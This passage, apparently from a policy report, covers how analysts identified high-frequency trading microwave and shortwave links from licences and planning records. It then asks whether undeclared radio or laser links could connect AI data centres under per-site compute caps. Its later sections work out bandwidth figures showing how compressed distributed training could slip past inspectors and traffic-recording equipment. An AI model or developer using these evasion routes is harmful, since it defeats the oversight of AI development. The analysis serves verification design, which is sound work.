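An analyst can use a mast's height to estimate the limit on its longest hop. KentOnline reported that the site offered the best line of sight to a mast in Belgium. If that mast was as tall as the one at Houtem, and both dishes were at the top, the beam would be about 282 m above the sea at its midpoint. By the same formulas as before, that height allows a hop of about 128 km at 7.45 GHz, some 40 km longer than Jump's crossing.

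Vigilant also had to explain the mast to its neighbors, which the license register does not record. According to Themis Trading, Vigilant talked about data transmission at public meetings in late 2015 but avoided mentioning the advantage to DRW's trading, which residents worked out for themselves. By January 2017, Vigilant was openly arguing in a statement to KentOnline that its mast would meet the needs of "the entire financial sector".

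A competitor, New Line Networks, applied to build a 305 m mast at Kings End Farm, less than a mile away. By July 2016 both applications were public, and the countryside charity CPRE Kent (2016) had objected to them. Each company said its mast could carry the other's equipment. The planning officer, Andrew Somerville, counted this against both applications, because national policy was to keep the number of masts to a minimum. He also thought the masts would harm the landscape and historic sites such as Richborough Fort.

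Ash Parish Council voted against Vigilant's mast in February 2016. The decision belonged to Dover District Council, although Themis Trading treated the parish vote as final. In January 2017 the district's planning committee refused Vigilant's application by nine votes with one abstention, and New Line's unanimously. Out-Law's *Dover council rejects plans for high-speed trading masts* mixes up the two companies' masts, but explains that both could appeal and that about a third of such appeals succeed. In August Vigilant (2017) announced that it would not appeal. All the competing networks were still taking the southern detour in 2019, according to MacKenzie.

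Vigilant had licenses for Richborough, where it had no tower and never got permission to build one. The case is a warning for anyone who maps routes from licenses on the assumption, made by Bhattacherjee and colleagues, that a firm has to choose its towers before it can file. A program that treated every British license as a working hop could have drawn a link through a mast that did not exist.

Some planning records are much less informative. Planning Records (2024), a website that republishes council data, lists a microwave tower on Richborough Road in Ash that Dover approved on January 12, 2024. The entry gives a reference number and exact coordinates, but no applicant, height or user. Nothing in it connects the tower with trading, though the location may remind an analyst of Vigilant's plan.

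Other British records can help identify owners. In his introduction to *Shortwave Trading*, a guest post by Bob (2018) about antennas near Chicago, Laumonier said he had searched UK public records and used information from contacts in the US and the EU. He reported finding at least five trading firms behind the shell names in a newer set of radio projects.

These investigations date from 2014 to 2018, so they can't show which European license registers are open in 2026. Researchers also have to check access country by country. A search that worked in Britain would cover only the British end of a route to Frankfurt, and Laumonier's experience in Belgium suggests the next stretch could be much harder to trace.

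### The field and the towers in Aurora

In 2016 Jump paid $14 million for 31 acres beside CME's data center, far more land than a few dishes needed. MacKenzie heard that Jump planned to resell most of it. By 2019 a brick building about the size of a one-car garage stood there, with small dishes on poles outside and an underground cable to CME.

A photograph that Bloomberg published in May 2017 was the first public sign of what Jump was doing. It showed a diesel generator in the field and a short pole with two small antennas. MacKenzie explains that the antennas' slight upward tilt showed they were aimed at a taller tower nearby, so this was the short first hop of a route.

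BloombergQuint reported that the building was part of New Line Networks, a joint venture of Jump and Virtu Financial, another large high-frequency trading firm. The article also identified World Class Wireless as Jump, as Laumonier had in 2014. This supports the connection between the two licensees that the wcwtech.com address on New Line's licenses had suggested.

With the names from Laumonier, the Aurora reporting and Laughlin and colleagues' 2014 paper, most of the leading networks have a known firm behind them:

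| Name on licenses or applications | Firm behind it | Who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| New Line Networks | Jump Trading and Virtu Financial | BloombergQuint |
| World Class Wireless | Jump Trading | Laumonier, BloombergQuint |
| Webline Holdings | DRW | BloombergQuint |
| Vigilant Global | DRW | Laumonier, Themis Trading |
| Global Connect | Flow Traders | Laumonier |
| Jefferson Microwave | McKay Brothers | Laughlin and colleagues |

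Laumonier and BloombergQuint state these connections without showing documents. Where they agree, the later source could have relied on the earlier one. But the filings contain separate evidence, a match between New Line's e-mail address and Jump's other company.

DRW's ownership, as well as reliability, may help explain why Webline survived with a slower route to Secaucus. DRW could use the network for its own trades without having to win customers.

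A dispute over two towers revealed more. CME sold its data center to CyrusOne, a property company, in March 2016. CyrusOne then built a 350-foot (107 m) tower beside the building, with room for about 35 dishes. The city of Aurora had approved the tower on condition that traders could rent space at fair market rates. MacKenzie was told that every dish would have the same length of cable into the data center, wherever it hung on the tower. This arrangement would have made the roadside poles, and much of the value of Jump's field, obsolete.

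Before anyone had used the new tower, a smaller company, Scientel, proposed a 195-foot (59 m) tower about 1,000 feet to the east. CyrusOne objected that it would block signals. The city council rejected Scientel's tower by 7 votes to 3 in November 2017, but approved it by 9 to 3 in January 2018. CyrusOne then sued both the council and Scientel. The case was still in court when BloombergQuint described it in 2019.

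The court papers included e-mails that would not appear in a license application. In June 2017, within days of Scientel's formal request, an outside engineer working for CyrusOne asked for the tower's coordinates so they could do a frequency study and "come up with some reasons for objecting". The e-mail is a good reason to be careful with technical studies that a company commissions for a lawsuit, though it does not show that the interference claim was false.

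Scientel told the city that it wanted to serve towns and public safety agencies. Of its 28 planned antennas, 24 were for that work and four were for "private" purposes. It also held FCC licenses to transmit between Aurora and New Jersey, which looked like a trading route. Better evidence of this came from an earlier lawsuit, in which Scientel accused a former employee of stealing documents. One file had "ICE - NY4" in its title, apparently a reference to the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange and to the data center in Secaucus. Scientel described the file as a cost estimate for a project for one of its largest clients in the financial industry. Another file's title included "Aurora to NY4 Link Data".

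These papers come closer to identifying the user of a link than any license file does. They show that Scientel had a financial client and had planned a network on this corridor, but they don't name the client or prove that the Aurora tower was for the same project. Industry sources repeatedly suggested that the client was Citadel, the hedge fund group, but BloombergQuint cited no document supporting this, and Citadel did not respond to its questions. Scientel said its customers' names were proprietary. Even a co-founder of McKay, a leading competitor, said that everybody in the trade was trying to work out who the client was.

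### What insiders told MacKenzie

MacKenzie spent years interviewing high-frequency traders and the people who build their networks. His interviews are most useful for learning which networks still mattered. He counted three firms in the race in 2019, far fewer than the nine complete sets of licenses from 2020, but both counts can be right because a network too slow to win the race may still have other uses. He does not name the three firms, but they were probably the operators of New Line, Webline and Jefferson. BloombergQuint names New Line, McKay and DRW as the firms that had moved closest to CME.

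MacKenzie's count of 17 links built since 2010 also helps to test the license maps. At least 22 names on those maps had a complete route on paper at some point: fifteen in 2012, six new ones in 2020, and National Tower Company in between. A few of the later networks may have been finished after he wrote, but the difference still suggests that some licensed routes never went into service or that some networks changed names. He may also have missed some links.

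People who know the business can also supply names that never appeared on a license. Conversable Economist's *The Physicality of Technology* (2024) reports that the computer scientist Alex Pilosov led construction of the first microwave link for high-frequency trading between Chicago and New Jersey in 2010. This fits Shkilko and Sokolov's statement that the first network was running by the end of that year, though the 2010 date could also mean that construction began then and finished later. Pilosov's name alone does not show which licensee's route it was.

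Interviews work well in this industry partly because staff often move between firms, as MacKenzie noted in the London Review of Books, so many people know how their competitors operate. But readers usually can't check what an unnamed source says, and sources may have reasons to talk up their own network or expose a rival's. MacKenzie marks much of this material as something he was told. He could not find out what rent CyrusOne would charge for its tower, or whether Scientel was building for a trading firm.

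## Shortwave links found from their antennas and experimental licenses

The microwave links that Jump and its rivals ran to Cornwall ended at a transatlantic cable, because there is nowhere to put towers in the ocean. For a single hop of 3,000 km, the formula used earlier gives an Earth bulge of about 135 km, so both antennas would have to be in space.

Shortwave radio, at roughly 2 to 25 MHz, can follow the curve of the Earth because the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged gas high in the atmosphere, bends the waves back toward the ground, which reflects them up again. (Engineers call these frequencies HF, for "high frequency", which is unrelated to high-frequency trading.) The Shortwave Modernization Coalition (2023), a group of trading firms, told the FCC that one transmitting site and one receiving site are enough to span an ocean.

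In slides from June 2018, Bob Van Valzah, the guest author on Laumonier's blog, put the latency from CME to Europe at about 20 ms by shortwave and 30 ms by fiber. Both figures are a little low for Frankfurt, which is about 7,000 km from Aurora:

light along the geodesic: about 23.3 ms

shortwave, with three bounces off a layer 300 km up: about 24.6 ms

perfectly straight fiber: about 35 ms

A Wall Street Journal article does support the gap of roughly 10 ms, though. *Ham Radio Enthusiasts vs. High-Frequency Traders* (Osipovich, 2023) cites data from the exchange operator Deutsche Börse indicating that shortwave is 9 ms faster than undersea cable between Chicago and Frankfurt. By comparison, firms on the Chicago–New Jersey corridor were competing over a single microsecond.

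Shortwave links are fast but have a very low data rate. Van Valzah gives a few kilobits per second, comparable to a dial-up modem, and warns that a 64-byte message could use up the whole 10 ms advantage. But a 64-byte message takes 10 ms only on a link of about 51 kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second it would take 102 ms and arrive long after the fiber copy. Such a link can send only about 50 bits in 10 ms, enough for a short code that means "the E-Mini has risen" but not for an ordinary trading message.

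Shortwave is also unreliable. The height of the ionosphere changes with the time of day, the season and the 11-year solar cycle, so operators have to keep switching frequencies. A firm that trades over shortwave still needs fiber for messages that are too long to send by radio or get lost in transmission.

### The tower in West Chicago

Van Valzah, a radio amateur who had worked as a performance engineer for trading firms in Chicago, was between jobs in early 2018. According to his first post, he detoured through an industrial park in West Chicago that March because his usual bike path was muddy, and saw a tower with four huge antennas and a microwave dish. The antennas looked like those amateurs use to talk across oceans.

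Bob first ruled out a cell tower, since those nearly always have a triangular frame with several antennas on each side, and this one had none. He then found that U.S. Cellular, a mobile phone company, had built the tower in 2009 and sold it at the end of 2014. A 2012 Google Street View picture showed the triangular frame, already without antennas.

At the base he found a barbed-wire fence and an electricity panel with room for four meters. According to Technology Evangelist's *The West Chicago Radio Tower Mystery*, an outline of an interview with him, the meters showed that only one organization was using the tower. In a pile of garbage he noticed a box from a maker of software-defined radios, in which software does most of the signal processing. Such radios are more common in research than in finished commercial networks, which suggested that somebody was still experimenting.

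The shortwave antennas pointed northeast, the direction of Europe from Chicago, and the dish pointed at CME's data center in Aurora. Van Valzah concluded that he had found a trading link to London and Frankfurt.

The dish was better evidence of trading than the big antennas, because many people have reasons to transmit overseas but few need a fast connection to a futures exchange. The SWLing Post's *Shortwave Trading Part IV* (2018) says a plausible site needs at least a shortwave antenna that points toward a distant market and a way to connect to a nearby one.

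### Nine records near Aurora

Next he searched the FCC's records for experimental shortwave sites within 100 miles of CME. An experimental license lets the holder test radio technology on frequencies or in ways that the ordinary rules may not allow. The search returned nine results. Two were bogus, four had no shortwave antennas, and one was the tower he already knew. The last two, in Wanatah, Indiana, and Elburn, Illinois, were new to him.

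| Site | Shortwave power | Apparent connection to CME |
|---|---|---|
| West Chicago | 36 kW | Dish aimed at the data center |
| Wanatah | 768 kW | Microwave to Oak Forest, Illinois, then a local internet provider's network |
| Elburn | 808 kW | Dish aimed along a 16-mile path to the data center |

The power figures are probably effective radiated power, which accounts for how tightly an antenna focuses its beam, since the coalition later asked for transmitters of only 20 kW.

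Van Valzah examined Wanatah in aerial pictures and then from the nearest public road. Its connection to CME is the least certain of the three. He traced the tower owner's microwave links about two-thirds of the way to Aurora and found that the internet provider's network covered the rest. This route could have carried trading data or any other customer's data.

At Elburn he could not find a license for the microwave dish, so he took GPS coordinates for the tower and for a point underneath the dish's path. The line between them led to CME. The FCC's record gave the heading of the shortwave antennas as 48 degrees. From Aurora, the geodesic to London starts at about 48 degrees and the one to Frankfurt at about 46. A shortwave beam is wide enough to cover both cities, so we can't tell from the heading which one the link served.

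He also looked at the East Coast, where a site at Riverhead, on Long Island, had new antennas in late 2017 and a dish that pointed toward Secaucus. The FCC had approved construction at Alpine, New Jersey, in August 2017, but he found no shortwave antenna there the following June. Alpine and the four empty sites near Chicago are a strong reason not to count experimental licenses as working links. Even real installations could change quickly, as when two antennas disappeared from the West Chicago tower between his photographs of March 10 and April 22.

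Some expired licenses dated from late 2011, so firms may have been trying shortwave within a year or so of the first microwave route to New Jersey.

### From license names to trading firms

Van Valzah had information about who owned the sites but kept it to himself, partly because he did not want to anger potential employers. ARRL's *Experiments Look to Leverage Low-Latency HF to Shave Microseconds off Trade Times* (2018), a news item from the US association for amateur radio, named Toggle Communications as the user of the West Chicago tower. It also repeated a Bloomberg report that New Line Networks, the joint venture of Jump and Virtu, was responsible for a site near Maple Park. This was almost certainly the site that Van Valzah had found in Elburn, which is next to Maple Park.

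ARRL found no experimental license in New Line's name, but found one that Virtu had taken over from Services Development, with sites in Aurora, Chicago, Secaucus and Homer, Alaska. The Alaska site would make sense for a link to Tokyo.

The connection between Toggle and a trading firm became public in April 2023, when the Shortwave Modernization Coalition petitioned the FCC for permanent shortwave rules. A footnote near the start of the petition connects eight experimental licensees with the coalition's members, and a later one gives their call signs:

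| Experimental licensee | Call sign | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Toggle Communications | WI2XAJ | IMC Trading |
| RCA Telecom | WM2XTS | IMC Trading |
| Skycast Services | WI2XER | DRW |
| 10Band | WI2XNX | Jump and Virtu, through NLN Holdings |
| County Information Services | WN2XCR | Optiver |
| m-Wave Networks | WL2XEE | Tower Research Capital |
| Rockland Wireless | WK2XJK | Tower Research Capital |
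| Alpha Bravo Communications | WM2XZU | Tower Research Capital |

An IMC affiliate held the license for the tower that Van Valzah noticed from his bicycle. The joint venture's license was in the name of 10Band, which may be why ARRL's search for New Line found nothing.

The petition is much better evidence of ownership than a shared e-mail address or an unnamed source, because the firms' own executives and lawyers signed it. It also supports the earlier press reports about New Line's microwave network. NLN Holdings has the same initials and the same two parent companies as New Line Networks, and it lists the same Chicago office suite as Jump.

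The firms identified themselves because they needed their experiments as evidence. Employees of five members or their affiliates supplied signed declarations. The petition describes systems that listen for other users before transmitting and change frequency when another signal appears, as well as members' tests of shortwave as a backup for their main links. But its list of licensees covers only companies that had joined the coalition and gives no sites, so an analyst still has to look up the call sign to connect a name with a tower.

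### A link with one visible end

The microwave reconstructions started from the FCC's database, whereas Van Valzah started from a tower and used the database to find others like it. A shortwave link has no intermediate towers to connect, and the far end may not appear in US records because a station in Europe that only receives needs no FCC license. He had heard rumors of sites in Frankfurt, Canada and Brazil but located none. He had good evidence that the three Midwestern sites were built for trading with Europe, but it does not show where the signals were received or whether anyone traded on them.

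Applications for experimental licenses are in the Experimental Licensing System, which is separate from the ULS. They can disclose the site, frequencies, power and type of signal, but the applicant may ask the FCC to withhold commercially sensitive parts. RCA Telecom withheld its antenna patterns, antenna orientation and test plans, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). An ordinary microwave license would have disclosed the orientation.

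Redaction did not always hide what a license was for. Skycast asked the FCC to withhold an exhibit, but the request gave the exhibit's title, which included the words "North America-to-Europe Wideband HF Program". Anyone who read the request could tell that the link was meant to reach Europe.

Skywave Networks, a competitor that sells its own shortwave technology, tried to obtain the withheld material from all eight licensees in the table except 10Band. It argued that firms that relied on their experiments to seek new rules should have to show the details. The FCC refused in December 2025, because disclosure could help competitors copy the technology and the petition for new rules already included a 35-page engineering study. Toggle had not filed a formal request for secrecy with its application, but the FCC protected the material because Toggle had made such a request for largely the same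 material in 2015.

### The petition for permanent rules

Experimental licenses are temporary and generally not meant for business use. Industry veterans told Osipovich that firms that use them for trading are in a legal gray area. One, a former head of wireless engineering at Jump, said the big companies had always worried about losing their licenses.

The coalition asked the FCC to let businesses send data between fixed points on shared frequencies from 2 to 25 MHz, using up to 20 kW of transmitter power and channels up to 50 kHz wide. It argued that businesses hardly used these frequencies. Only 61 of the 21,507 active licenses in this range were in the Industrial/Business Pool. This count is weak evidence that the spectrum is empty. According to the petition, the existing rules exclude most businesses, and the count comes from the ULS, which does not cover federal agencies' own stations.

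Radio amateurs objected strongly. They may transmit with at most 1,500 W, and many use 100 W. Much of the hobby is picking out faint signals from far away. Radio World reported more than 800 comments on the petition. ARRL (2023) called the proposal "seriously flawed" after its laboratory studied it, and in a later filing ARRL (2023) asked the FCC to deny or dismiss the petition.

The coalition replied that it did not want amateur frequencies and that its members had received no verified complaint of harmful interference in several years of experiments. Its law firm had commissioned an engineering study that used 5,760 runs of a standard model of shortwave propagation. The study found that users of the same channel could interfere with each other at some times and places, but that switching frequencies could prevent harm. It also found that harmful interference between neighboring channels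 was very unlikely if transmitters cut their stray emissions by 35 decibels.

A cut of 35 decibels divides power by about 3,200, so a 20 kW transmitter could still leak around 6 W outside its channel. That is low power by commercial standards, but a directional antenna would concentrate it, and amateurs sometimes listen for signals of similar strength. The proposed limit tightens to 50 decibels, or 0.2 W, farther from the channel. Whether this is enough depends on how close the traders' channels would be to the amateur bands, which the petition does not specify.

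The lack of verified complaints is weaker evidence against interference than it appears. In early 2021 a law firm representing unnamed people sent most of the coalition's members a letter alleging interference. The coalition dismissed the letter partly because it gave no location or call sign. But Experimental Radio News' *HF trading lobby presses on* reports that the FCC had routinely excused experimental shortwave stations from identifying themselves on the air. A listener might therefore have had no way to learn the call sign. One of these stations, Rockland Wireless's at Alpine, also had permission to use frequencies that include the amateur 20-meter band. The coalition's promise to stay out of amateur spectrum applied to the rules it was requesting, not to every license its members already held.

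Federal users of the spectrum were also worried, and NTIA, the agency that manages that use, filed comments on their concerns in August 2023 (NTIA, 2023). The Coast Guard objected that more traffic would raise the noise level for everyone, according to Amateur Radio Newsline's *Financial Traders Renew Plea for Use of HF Bands*. Newsline also relayed ARRL's claim that amateur monitors had detected what they believed was trading interference on the 20-meter band in 2024.

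The FCC had still not ruled on the petition when the coalition's consultants met its staff in December 2025 and complained that "permanent inaction is ultimately a form of denial". That month, after established users complained of interference, the FCC withdrew existing licensees' exemptions from station identification and warned that they could lose their licenses if they disobeyed. Stations now have to identify themselves by voice or in Morse code, without encryption, so anyone with a shortwave receiver can match a signal to a license. Reports from early 2026, including Radio World's *Financial Traders Seek Permanency for Shortwave Data*, describe the petition as still pending, and no decision was publicly known by October 2026.

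## Whether an undeclared link between AI sites could run over radio

A trading signal takes only a few bits, but computers training an AI model together have to exchange billions of numbers repeatedly for weeks. Radio is far too slow for the usual training methods, but newer ones exchange much less data.

### Why a cap on each site depends on the links between sites

A per-site cap limits how much AI computing power one facility may hold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example of how a developer could get around one. The developer could split a training run that needs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips across twenty connected data centers with 5,000 each. Under a cap of 5,000, an inspector who counted the chips at any one site would find no violation. An agreement with a per-site cap therefore also needs rules about data connections. If the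 parties must report every connection between AI sites, an unreported one is an undeclared link.

Developers already train across sites for ordinary business reasons. Google trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models in several data centers. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) between two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025). In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers.

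Some proposals limit the training run instead of the site. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP (arithmetic operations) per run, which sixteen H100s would reach in about a week. An inspector has to know which sites took part in a run to add up its operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that also moves every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centers and restricts research on distributed training. A developer who wants to avoid monitoring would have to keep each cluster below that size, so it works much like a per-site cap.

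### How the proposals would look for a link

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists inspections, satellite images and suppliers' records as ways to find hidden AI clusters, and notes that inspections get harder when developers spread training over many small clusters. There are also far more small sites to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW, but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. A site with 5,000 H100s would be among the thousands of smaller ones, since it draws about 7 MW (roughly 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling).

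According to the same taxonomy, intelligence agencies could watch network traffic for signs of a large training run, but the most distinctive traffic stays inside the data center. That is true of a run at one site, but when several sites train one model, some of that traffic has to leave the buildings, where an outsider might notice it.

An undeclared link may still be difficult to recognize. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes disguising the traffic as "likely possible" and gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model whose training sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It also quotes Ramiah and colleagues, who call the usefulness of networking restrictions against distributed training "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now manage with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

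The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) records all data that enter and leave a declared cluster. It would catch an undeclared link only if the traffic passed through the recording equipment, and finding undeclared computers is outside its scope. The comparison with trading networks does not come from these proposals.

### A trillion parameters over a trading route

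The simplest way to train across sites is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the training data. In each step, every site computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to adjust the model. The sites exchange and average their gradients, make the same adjustment, and begin the next step.

Epoch AI estimates that a very large run would take one step about every 5 seconds. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, the exchange after each step would take:

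size of the gradient: 10¹² × 2 bytes × 8 = 16 terabits

all fifteen trading routes of 2012: 16 terabits / 3.4 gigabits per second ≈ 78 minutes

fiber at 100 terabits per second: 16 / 100 = 0.16 seconds

The individual routes that Laughlin and colleagues mapped had maximum data rates of 135 to 382 megabits per second. At 165 megabits per second, the exchange would take 27 hours. To keep up with a step every 5 seconds, a link would need to carry 3.2 terabits per second, over 900 times the combined capacity of all fifteen routes.

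That figure assumes that the computers keep working while the gradients are in transit. Epoch AI more cautiously assumes that they wait, and allows 250 milliseconds per exchange so that the waiting adds at most 5% to the run. The link would then need 64 terabits per second. One pair of optical fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, or 51 terabits per second, so two pairs would be enough.

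Epoch AI's own example is much larger, with 72 trillion parameters and 23 sites on a 4,800 km network. Neighboring sites would need 6,000 terabits per second between them, which would take about 120 fiber pairs. The network would still cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

Radio saves 2.4 milliseconds between Aurora and New Jersey, which is negligible in a step that lasts 5 seconds. An AI developer would have a reason to choose radio only if fiber were unavailable or too easy for inspectors to find.

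### Links without a license of their own

Radios have improved since 2012, but their capacity still depends largely on the width of their channels. The trading networks got roughly 5 bits per second from each hertz of their 30 and 40 MHz channels. A modern microwave link can combine several wider channels and carry a few gigabits per second. The millimeter-wave bands, at much higher frequencies, have room for 2 GHz channels, which would carry about 10 gigabits per second at the same efficiency. Laser terminals, which send infrared beams through the air, have similar capacities.

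The table gives rough figures for equipment on the market and its status under US rules. The last column shows how long it would take to send the 16-terabit gradient.

| Link | Capacity | Length of a hop | License | Time for 16 terabits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave, 6 to 23 GHz | Up to a few Gbps | Tens of km at the lower frequencies | Individual, in the ULS | An hour or more |
| Millimeter wave, 70 and 80 GHz | 10 to 20 Gbps | A few km | One nationwide license, with each link registered separately | 13 to 27 minutes |
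| Millimeter wave, 57 to 71 GHz | Up to about 10 Gbps | About 1 km | None | 27 minutes or more |
| Laser | Up to about 20 Gbps | Up to about 20 km in clear air | None | 13 minutes or more |

Operators of 70 and 80 GHz links register the position of each link with a private database manager, so a search of the ULS for individual licenses would miss these records. Infrared laser links need no FCC license, because the FCC's rules define radio waves as frequencies below 3,000 GHz and infrared light is far above that.

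Two AI sites a few kilometers apart could therefore have a link of 10 or 20 gigabits per second without an individual license. This is still much too slow for ordinary data parallelism. Reaching 3.2 terabits per second would take 160 laser links, and that many terminals would be hard to hide. A 1,000 km chain of lasers would need at least fifty hops, and fog on any one hop could cut the link. An agreement could remove much of the short-range problem by counting all of one owner's sites within about 20 km as a single facility.

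### Training methods that exchange less

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, reduces the traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps. The sites then exchange the changes in their parameters since the last exchange, combine them, and continue from the same updated model. If they do this every 30 steps, they send one set of numbers for every 30 that data parallelism would send.

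Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the model into 24 fragments and exchange one at each step. Every parameter is exchanged once in 24 steps, and the chips keep working while the data are on the way. The researchers, at Google, simulated the bandwidth needed to train a model with 5 billion parameters at two data centers with one-second steps:

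| Method | Chips busy 50% of the time | Chips busy 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 49 Gbps | 195 Gbps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits per number | 0.58 Gbps | 2.2 Gbps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per number | 0.15 Gbps | 0.53 Gbps |

Most of the 2012 trading routes could carry the smallest figure, 150 megabits per second. Keeping the chips almost fully busy takes 530 megabits per second, which is the maximum rate on the Illinois microwave license used as an example earlier.

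Douillard and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in different parts of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as in one data center, while data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. They call the comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone seriously planning to use data parallelism would have reserved more bandwidth.

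Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compressed the updates much further in *Covenant-72B*. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Participants could join and leave freely, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. About 17 contributed to an average round. In each round they trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged updates.

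The compression keeps only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 and rounds each of them to 2 bits. Another 12 bits give the position in the block. Each participant stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so large parts of the omitted information arrive late instead of disappearing. The size of one update follows from these numbers:

changes sent: 72 billion / 64 ≈ 1.13 billion

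size of an update: 1.13 billion × 14 bits ≈ 15.8 gigabits

A trading route with 165 megabits per second in each direction could exchange two such updates in about 95 seconds. If two sites trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, their chips would be busy about 93% of the time. One ordinary Chicago–New Jersey route from 2012 therefore had enough capacity for two sites to train a 72-billion-parameter model this way.

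The communication time that Lidin and colleagues report is harder to reconcile with the size of the updates. They give an average of 70 seconds, with each participant limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those rates, one upload would take 143 seconds, and downloading updates from nineteen others would take 10 minutes. The reported time would be about right if the limits applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips, though they do not say so. This discrepancy does not affect the calculation for two sites, which uses only the size of an update.

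For a trillion parameters, the same compression gives:

size of an update: 10¹² / 64 × 14 bits ≈ 219 gigabits

time for 30 steps of 5 seconds: 150 seconds

rate needed: 219 / 150 ≈ 1.5 gigabits per second

This is about 2,000 times less than data parallelism needs, and a modern microwave link could carry it, provided the chips can keep working during the exchange. Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers would need about 33 gigabits per second, which would take two of the fastest laser links.

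A strict per-site cap would make the link easier to build. A site with fewer chips takes longer over each step, which leaves more time to send an update of the same size. At 40 seconds per step, the pace of Covenant-72B, the data rate needed for a trillion-parameter model falls to about 0.18 gigabits per second. Adding sites raises the required rate under Lidin and colleagues' method, because each site downloads every other site's update. With twenty sites, each would receive nineteen times as much data as with two. In Douillard and colleagues' simulations, sites instead pass partial sums around a ring, so going from two sites to twenty less than doubles the required bandwidth.

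### How far the results extend to larger models

The figures for a trillion parameters are extrapolations. Douillard and colleagues compared quality only up to 9 billion parameters, where their method matched data parallelism. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a low-communication method for models above 100 billion parameters and claims a 357-fold speedup with negligible loss, presumably compared with conventional training over the same slow connections.

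Covenant-72B is roughly as good as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but 80.6% against 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Meta trained its model on different data, and nearly twice as much of it, so the comparison is little help in judging how much the compression reduced performance.

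Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. This is around a thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of in October 2025, but nearly 50 times the monitoring threshold in the draft treaty. A run above that threshold has therefore already taken place over ordinary internet connections, with chips in small groups.

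The evidence about quality is mixed. Douillard and colleagues found that reducing the numbers they sent to 4 bits raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but that 2 bits raised it by 32%. Lidin and colleagues were able to use 2 bits, possibly because they stored the omitted changes for later. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), Acker, Becker and colleagues warn that most studies compare the error during training and rarely test how well the finished model performs. Douillard and colleagues report that Acker and Becker's version of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism, but that their own did not. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research by Charles and colleagues in which DiLoCo became more effective as models grew, and in some settings beat data parallelism. If that holds at the largest scale, poor quality will not deter an evader for long.

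Memory could be a firmer limit. In these methods every site holds a complete copy of the model, and training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would then need 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A site with 5,000 chips has enough, but one with sixteen H100s could hold only about 80 billion parameters. A very low cap would therefore limit the model's size whatever links the sites had, unless the developer split the model between sites, which requires much more frequent exchanges.

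Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that the computing power of internet-based training runs is growing about twentyfold a year, but is unlikely to match what the leading developers use before 2030. The obstacle is assembling enough chips from many contributors, which would not stop a company or government that already owned several large sites and only needed to connect them.

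### Whether anyone would choose radio

The compression that makes training feasible over radio also makes it feasible over ordinary internet service, which nearly every data center already has. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through a commercial cloud storage service. A developer who did the same would need no new link, and encryption would hide what the updates contained.

Epoch AI expects much of the computing power in a very large project to go into generating training data and into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Both need even less bandwidth than the training in the examples above and are easier to divide between sites. A billion tokens of generated text, at 4 bytes each, come to 32 gigabits, which a trading route running at 165 megabits per second could carry in just over three minutes. The site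 generating the text also needs an updated copy of the model from time to time. A model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a courier could carry on a portable drive.

Some commercial radio routes connect cloud data centers. The service that McKay Brothers (2026) announced in October also links Amazon's Columbus and Ashburn hubs, in under 2 milliseconds. It is meant to carry market data and trading signals, and the announcement gives no bandwidth. If the circuits resemble the 10-megabit ones a seller quoted to network engineers in 2020, one Covenant-72B update would take 26 minutes to send. But customers may send their own signals over the routes, and an analyst who found the towers in the ULS would have no reason to suspect anything but trading.

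If inspectors were recording a site's internet connection, as they would under the fingerprinting proposal, radio would be more attractive because the developer would need a way around the recording equipment. A laser terminal aimed at another site within about 20 km could carry compressed updates for a trillion-parameter model. A search of the ULS would not reveal the terminal, but visiting inspectors could find it because the beam needs a clear path from a roof or window.

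## Why the method does not carry over to fiber

An AI developer connecting two sites will nearly always use fiber. Light inside a fiber does not interfere with other signals, so spectrum regulators have no reason to license it, and fiber has no equivalent of the ULS.

Outsiders could map the trading networks because several conditions held at once. US law required applicants to submit a filing for every permanent link before switching it on. The filing gave the position of both ends, and anyone could read it. Owners also wanted the license because it protected their links from interference by other networks on the same channel. Fiber only partly meets some of these conditions and does not meet the others.

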